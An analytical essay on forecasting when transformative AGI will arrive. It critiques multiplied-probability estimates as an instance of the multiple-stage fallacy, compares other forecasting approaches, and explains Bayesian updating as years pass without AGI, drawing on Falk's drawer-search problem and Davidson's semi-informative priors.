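The multiplication was fine, but the later probabilities were probably far too low. Imagine that 20% of candidates are strong and survive each stage 90% of the time, while the other 80% are weak and survive each stage 40% of the time. Before the race, a candidate of unknown strength has an even chance at every stage, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. But the chance of surviving all six is

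0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 11%

or about seven times Silver's figure. Anyone who has survived five stages is probably strong, and so has an 87% chance at the sixth.

AGI could work the same way. If researchers invent AGI that learns quickly and costs less than $25 an hour, they can put millions of AI engineers to work on robots and power stations. The later steps should then be much more likely than they look today.

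Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's mistake and say they avoided it. For example, their 46% for chips and power is substantially higher than they would give without AGI in prospect. That is the right kind of adjustment, but it's hard to know whether it is big enough. Nobody has seen a world with cheap AGI, so we lack good intuitions about how quickly it could build robots. I expect most people to adjust too little, and 60% for robots in such a world seems low.

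Multiplication can still be a good method despite the fallacy. Companies routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of visitors who look at a product by the share of those who buy it. But they can check each share against thousands of earlier customers, and nobody can do that for AGI.

### Missing paths and lucky breaks

A separate objection is that the steps can make up for one another. Better software needs fewer chips, and a cleverer AI can manage with clumsier robots. One critic compared the method to asking whether the sum of five independent bell-curve quantities will be above average. The answer is one half. Someone who required all five to be above average would get

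0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

The reply was that the essay multiplies conditional probabilities, so it already allows for links between the steps. This only partly answers the criticism, because conditional probabilities account for steps that tend to succeed together, but the method still counts every future with a failed step as a failure, even if unusual success at another step could offset it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to prevent this by keeping the steps generic. They don't assume any particular kind of algorithm, and the only technical assumption they firmly commit to is that AGI will run on transistors. They also count a war or a depression as a failure only if it pushes transformative AGI past 2043. This approach works reasonably well for the disasters, but less well for robots and chips, where the number needed depends on how good the software is.

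The list is also lopsided, since it has five ways for a project that is on course to be derailed and none for a project that is behind to catch up. Another critic added three lucky breaks, such as an economic boom, and gave each a 5% chance of rescuing a late project. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The first five steps of the original estimate multiply to about 1%, and the chance of avoiding derailment is 38%, so the total becomes

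0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 ≈ 14%

Even at 1% each, the lucky breaks would raise the total to about 3%. They should probably be less likely than the derailments, because it takes far more to rescue a project that is decades behind than to delay one that is barely on time, as a war could. But leaving them out gives them a probability of zero, and the investment boom since 2023 looks a lot like one of them.

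### Whether human-like learning would be enough

Critics objected most directly to the second step. They argued that an AI that could learn as well as a person wouldn't need to learn any faster. People acquire most physical skills within ten years, and an experienced adult can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine in tens of hours. Developers could also run 10,000 copies at once. If the extra practice shortened training even tenfold, 20 years of learning would take two.

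The reply was that much depends on when AGI arrives, since one invented in 2038 would have less than five years to learn nearly every job. Copies also help less when practice has to happen in the real world. Companies have driven simulated cars for billions of miles, but they still need fleets on real roads, because simulations leave things out. One author struggled to picture how thousands of copies would learn to be swimming instructors by practising on children, but he accepted that the 40% could reasonably be higher.

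The critics make the stronger argument about most jobs. A profession has to train every new member separately, but developers can copy an AI once it has learned a job. AI might still fail to learn a few jobs with slow feedback before a deadline, but transformative AGI only has to do *nearly* all valuable work.

The underlying disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. Critics expect automated research to solve the problems with chips and robots early. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect early AGI to be expensive and unreliable, as new technologies usually are. They point out that steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for more steam engines, yet British income per person never grew faster than 1% a year in the 1700s. Engineers have likewise spent decades using computers to design better chips without a sudden jump in progress. These are fair precedents for tools that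 help researchers, but weaker ones for a machine that replaces them.

### A forecast that starts from other forecasts

Another entry in the contest reached about 14% for 2043 without multiplying a chain of steps. It began with four earlier forecasts, converted each into a probability for 2043, and took a weighted average:

0.4 × 21.9% + 0.2 × 58.3% + 0.2 × 13.5% + 0.2 × 8.2% ≈ 24.8%

It then adjusted this baseline for factors missing from the forecasts. New kinds of AI might raise the probability, while cheap labour in developing countries would lower it by reducing the incentive to automate. The final range was 7% to 21%, with a median of 13.9%.

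That is about 35 times the estimate from the ten steps, but part of the gap comes from the entry's broader definition of AGI. The entry also counted a lasting rise in world economic growth to about 6% a year, or a 40% fall in employment in a large sector, as AGI. Either could happen without AI that does nearly all work.

Starting from a baseline avoids the multiple-stage fallacy, but the result depends heavily on the choice of weights. The highest of the four figures comes from Cotra's work, and swapping its weight with the first forecast's would raise the baseline from 24.8% to 32%. The conversion to 2043 is also crude, because it assumes the probability grows by the same amount every year.

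### Applying the method to "never"

The same arithmetic can combine the reasons why transformative AGI might never exist. It will exist eventually only if no route blocks it permanently, so

P(never) = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

Here q₁ is the chance that the first route blocks it for good, q₂ is the chance that the second does if the first doesn't, and so on. With five routes at 5% each,

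1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Adding the five would double-count the overlaps and give 25%.

The rule also works backwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel left a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100. If all of that were permanent failure, split equally among five routes, each would get

1 − 0.8^(1/5) ≈ 4.4%

So a fairly large total doesn't require any single route to be likely.

This makes it easy to repeat the multiple-stage fallacy in the opposite direction. Few people like to give an obstacle a zero chance of causing failure, so a longer list produces a higher total chance of failure. Ten independent obstacles with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of failure, and twenty give 64%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noticed a similar problem when they listed 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it. Treating all 22 as equally likely gives transformative AGI a 9% chance, but someone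 who listed 20 successes and two failures would get 91%.

Shared causes distort the total as well. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI is extremely hard to build, in which case each of five routes has a 32% chance of blocking it. Otherwise each has a 2% chance. Taken alone, every route still has a 5% chance, since 0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.05. But the chance that at least one blocks it is

0.1 × (1 − 0.68⁵) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.98⁵) ≈ 17%

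instead of 23%. If the first route doesn't block AGI, that is some evidence that AGI isn't extremely hard, so the second route's chance falls to 4.1%. By the fifth it is down to 2.8%. Someone who enters 5% every time is making Silver's mistake.

The total would be only 5% if the five routes always blocked AGI together, and 25% if they never overlapped. Some routes may well tend not to overlap. Cheap AGI, for example, would remove the hardware problem but might frighten governments into a ban.

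Counting delays as permanent is usually a bigger mistake. In the estimate for 2100, the five kinds of derailment have chances of 10%, 5%, 10%, 5% and 2%, which combine to 28%. Most of these would end eventually. If one in ten of each were permanent, the chance that they prevent transformative AGI forever would be

1 − 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.998 ≈ 3%

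## Updating the probability as years pass without AGI

Every year that ends without AGI should make people slightly less confident that it will ever come. The size of the drop depends on how likely they thought it was to arrive by then.

### Searching a desk for a letter

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function in a Fruitless Search*, studied a simple version of this problem. You are looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that your assistant put it in your desk, which has eight equally likely drawers, and a 20% chance that he left it somewhere else. You open the drawers one at a time and find nothing.

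| Empty drawers so far | Chance it is in the next drawer | Chance it is in the desk at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 11% | 78% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer raises the chance that the letter is in the next one but lowers the chance that you will find it at all. If the desk has ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter is equally likely to be in any of the ten, each drawer starts with a 1 in 10 chance and you have an 80% chance of finding the letter. After four empty drawers, each of the remaining six has a 1 in 6 chance. Your chance of finding the letter falls to 67%, because two of those six drawers are locked.

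People find this surprisingly hard. Falk and colleagues gave versions of the problem to 61 students, and none who had to supply numbers got them all right. Some kept the chance for the whole desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others took off ten percentage points per empty drawer, which gives 10% after seven instead of 33%. Falk and colleagues think many students treated the probability as a fixed property of the desk rather than a measure of what they knew. Drawing the two locked drawers helped, and 18 of 54 students in a new group answered correctly. But none of them could solve the same problem when it was about waiting for a bus that might have stopped running.

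### The formula

Waiting for AGI is like waiting for that bus. Let p be the probability that AGI ever comes. Let F be the chance that it would have come by now, assuming that it comes at all. The chance of having no AGI by now was then 1 − pF, and the new probability that it ever comes is

p(1 − F) / (1 − pF)

Suppose that in 2000 someone gave AGI a 90% chance, spread evenly over the next hundred years. If it hasn't come after 50 years, she should believe in it with probability

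(0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%

Her probability that AGI will ever be built falls to 89% after 11 years without it and to 47% after 90 years. It falls by only 8 percentage points in the first 50 years, then by 35 in the next 40.

The same calculation is easier in odds. After years without AGI, the odds that it will ever come are the starting odds times 1 − F. Her odds start at 9 to 1 and fall to 4.5 to 1 halfway through the period.

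Someone who gives AGI a 100% chance of being built will not lower that probability, however many years pass without it. Sherlock Holmes is in the same position in a story that Falk and colleagues mention. He is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so each bust he smashes without finding it makes him more confident about the next one.

The result also depends on when people expected AGI. Every column in the table below starts from 90%. The bell curve is centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years. In the last column, if AGI is coming at all, it has the same chance of arriving every year, with an average wait of 50 years.

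| No AGI by | Spread evenly over the century | Bell curve around 2050 | Same chance every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 86% | 90% | 83% |
| 2050 | 82% | 82% | 77% |
| 2070 | 73% | 17% | 69% |
| 2090 | 47% | 0.03% | 60% |

A confident prediction of a date is easier to refute than a vague expectation. Anyone who shared Herbert Simon's confidence in 1965 that the wait would be at most twenty years should have become much more doubtful by 1985. Someone who had expected to wait a century or more had little reason to change her mind.

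### What the 2026 survey implies

Let p now be the chance that AGI arrives before 2100. For the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, p is 80%, and F is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The formula then gives

No AGI by 2050: (0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 67%

No AGI by 2065: (0.8 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 50%

On these numbers, someone who reaches 2065 without AGI should still give it even odds of arriving by 2100. The chance of it arriving soon also rises for a while, as it does with the drawers, from an average of about 1.7% a year until 2039 to 2.7% a year between 2050 and 2065 if AGI hasn't arrived by 2050.

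This is only an illustration, because it treats the whole panel as one person with the median views. The medians come from separate answers, and perhaps no expert holds this exact combination of views. The experts would also update by different amounts. If 2050 came without AGI, someone who had been nearly certain of it by 2040 would have been badly wrong, and we should then trust her less and the sceptics more.

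Like the panel's 20% today, the 33% left over in 2050 includes arrival after 2100. To update the probability of "never", divide it by the chance of having no AGI by the date in question. If someone gives permanent failure 5% today (an invented number) and otherwise agrees with the medians, her figure becomes

5% / 0.6 ≈ 8% in 2050

5% / 0.4 = 12.5% in 2065

5% / 0.2 = 25% in 2100

Even a wait until the end of the century would leave her thinking that AGI will probably come eventually.

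### Starting from very little information

These calculations need a starting probability, and the survey's comes from people who have watched AI improve. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, asked what someone should believe without having seen that progress. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a field. Once a year she hears how much effort and computation went into AI research, and that nobody has built AGI yet. By AGI, Davidson means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person for no more money.

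A quick way to estimate the probability is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. If each year without AGI counts as a failure, there were 64 by the end of 2020, so the chance was 1/66 for 2021 and about 20% for the period up to 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given AGI an unreasonably high chance of 50% in the first year and 91% within ten years.

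Davidson therefore chose a much lower chance for the first year, using four groups of comparable cases.

| Comparable cases | Suggested chance in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000, perhaps 1/300 or even 1/50 |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view |
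| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

He considers the top row, which is based on 11 successful projects with a median duration of 75 years, the most relevant. He lowers its estimate because a list of successes leaves out the failures. The second row is a check against implausibly high estimates, because if ten such technologies each had a high yearly chance, we should expect more revolutions per decade than we get. The data are best for mathematical conjectures, though these resemble AGI the least.

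Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and updates it with the rule

chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance in the first year, n is the number of failed years, and v sets how firmly someone holds her first estimate. Davidson mostly uses v = 1. With N = 300, the chance for 2021 is

1 / (300 + 64) = 1/364

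So 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. It falls because nobody knows how many years AGI might take, and each year without it suggests that the problem is harder than it looked. In the desk example, the chance for the next drawer rises instead, because you know there are only eight.

This version gives AGI about a 4% chance by 2036. Davidson then replaced calendar years with other measures of effort. If every 1% increase in the total amount of AI research counts as one attempt, the estimate rises to 8%, because the field has grown unusually fast. If every 1% increase in the size of the largest training run counts as one attempt, it rises to about 15%. Davidson averaged these versions, with 10% of the initial weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8% by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (5% to 35%).

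### Objections to the method

Starting the count in 1956 is arbitrary. Philosophers were trying to describe reasoning as a system of symbols by about 1650, and people have always wanted to automate their work. With a first-year chance of 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 1650 lowers the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 3.3%, and moving it to 5000 BC lowers it to 0.22%. But surely far less technological progress happened in a year in ancient Egypt than in 1990. When Davidson gave early years less weight, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only about 140 to 220 modern years, and the estimate was 4% to 5%.

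In Davidson's method, a 1/300 chance of AGI in the first year of serious effort amounts to a 25% chance within a century, and people can have reasonable opinions about that. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of the method, calls the method useless because a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability. This is a fair complaint about the term, but the 1/300 figure can be understood without it. It also doesn't matter whether a trial lasts a year or a month, provided the chance over the whole century stays the same.

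The rule also makes AGI more likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, which can't be right if researchers had to solve several problems first. Davidson tested models in which AGI has many separate requirements. These models gave much lower probabilities in the early decades, but after about 50 years their probabilities were within a factor of two of the simple rule's.

The most serious weakness is that the isolated observer knows nothing about what AI can do. Davidson left this out on purpose, to get a starting point that people could adjust. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term estimates too high, since AGI was clearly not about to arrive. He calculated that if there was still no AGI by the end of 2025, his estimated probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain. Over the same period, people who could see the models moved their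 expected dates closer. Progress in AI can be a good reason to keep expecting AGI, even though it hasn't arrived yet.

This is probably the main reason Davidson's 20% by 2100 is so far below the panel's 80%. For anyone who has followed AI since 2021, his figure is too low to use as a forecast. His method is more useful for estimating how much the failure to build AGI so far should lower the probability of AGI.

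### Why seventy years is weak evidence

Davidson also asked how much that failure should raise someone's probability that AGI is impossible. Suppose that person started at 20%.

| What counts as an attempt | Chance that AGI is impossible, by 2020 |
|---|---|
| Each year since 1956, with a first-year chance of 1/1,000 | 21% |
| The same, with 1/300 | 23% |
| The same, with 1/100 | 29% |
| The same, with 1/10 | 67% |
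| Each 1% increase in total research, central assumptions | 28% |
| Each 1% increase in the largest training run, aggressive assumptions | 50% |
| The same, but only once runs are big enough to match two weeks of a human brain | 22% |

Only someone who expected quick success should have changed her mind much. Someone who started with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and a 1/300 chance of success in the first year if it is possible, would need about 900 years of failure at one attempt a year to reach even odds that it is impossible. That 20% is itself high. A reader who estimates the chance of impossibility today, knowing nobody has built AGI yet, has already counted the seventy years of failure and shouldn't count them again.

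Most of those years also contained very little of the effort. Davidson's preferred source found that the number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year over two decades. If research had always grown at that rate, the share of all AI research done in the latest ten years would be

1 − 1/1.11¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Computation is even more concentrated in the most recent years. A machine that could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, would have cost about $1 billion in 2000 and far more before that. GPT-3, the largest training run when Davidson was writing, used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. That is less than the roughly 10²⁴ operations that a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs in its first thirty years. Five years later, Grok 4 used roughly 1,700 times as much as GPT-3.

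If AGI needs computing power on this scale, it couldn't have been built in the early decades, so its absence then is no evidence about whether it can be built later. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and, if it is possible, a 1/100 chance of building it in the first year counted. Counting all seventy years since 1956 raises the 20% to 30%, but counting only the years since 2000 raises it to 24%.

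However, future failures will be more informative because effort is growing. If companies train models with thousands of times today's computation and still don't get AGI, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting obstacle than the whole period before 2000. The 50% in the table comes from assuming that larger training runs drive most of the progress, and therefore that many serious attempts have already failed.

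A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that if the number of people interested in AI grows exponentially until someone builds AGI, most of them live shortly before that happens, so a typical one should expect AGI within about one doubling. At 11% growth a year, doubling takes less than seven years. But a researcher in 1970 could have made the same argument and would have been wrong. The argument also assumes that someone eventually builds AGI, so it can't be evidence against AGI never being built.

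Research effort can't keep growing forever. Once it levels off, AGI could take so long that the delay would be hard to distinguish from "never" in practice, even if AGI is possible. In one of Davidson's examples, the number of researchers grows by 12.9% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. Each further 1% increase in total research then takes longer than the one before. The chance of still having no AGI is 40% after 150 years of effort and 28% after 1.2 million years.

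How much a long wait should change the probability also depends on its cause. If governments banned large training runs from 2035 to 2065, those thirty years without AGI would be evidence that bans can last, but almost none that AGI is impossible, because nobody would have tested whether larger training runs could produce it.
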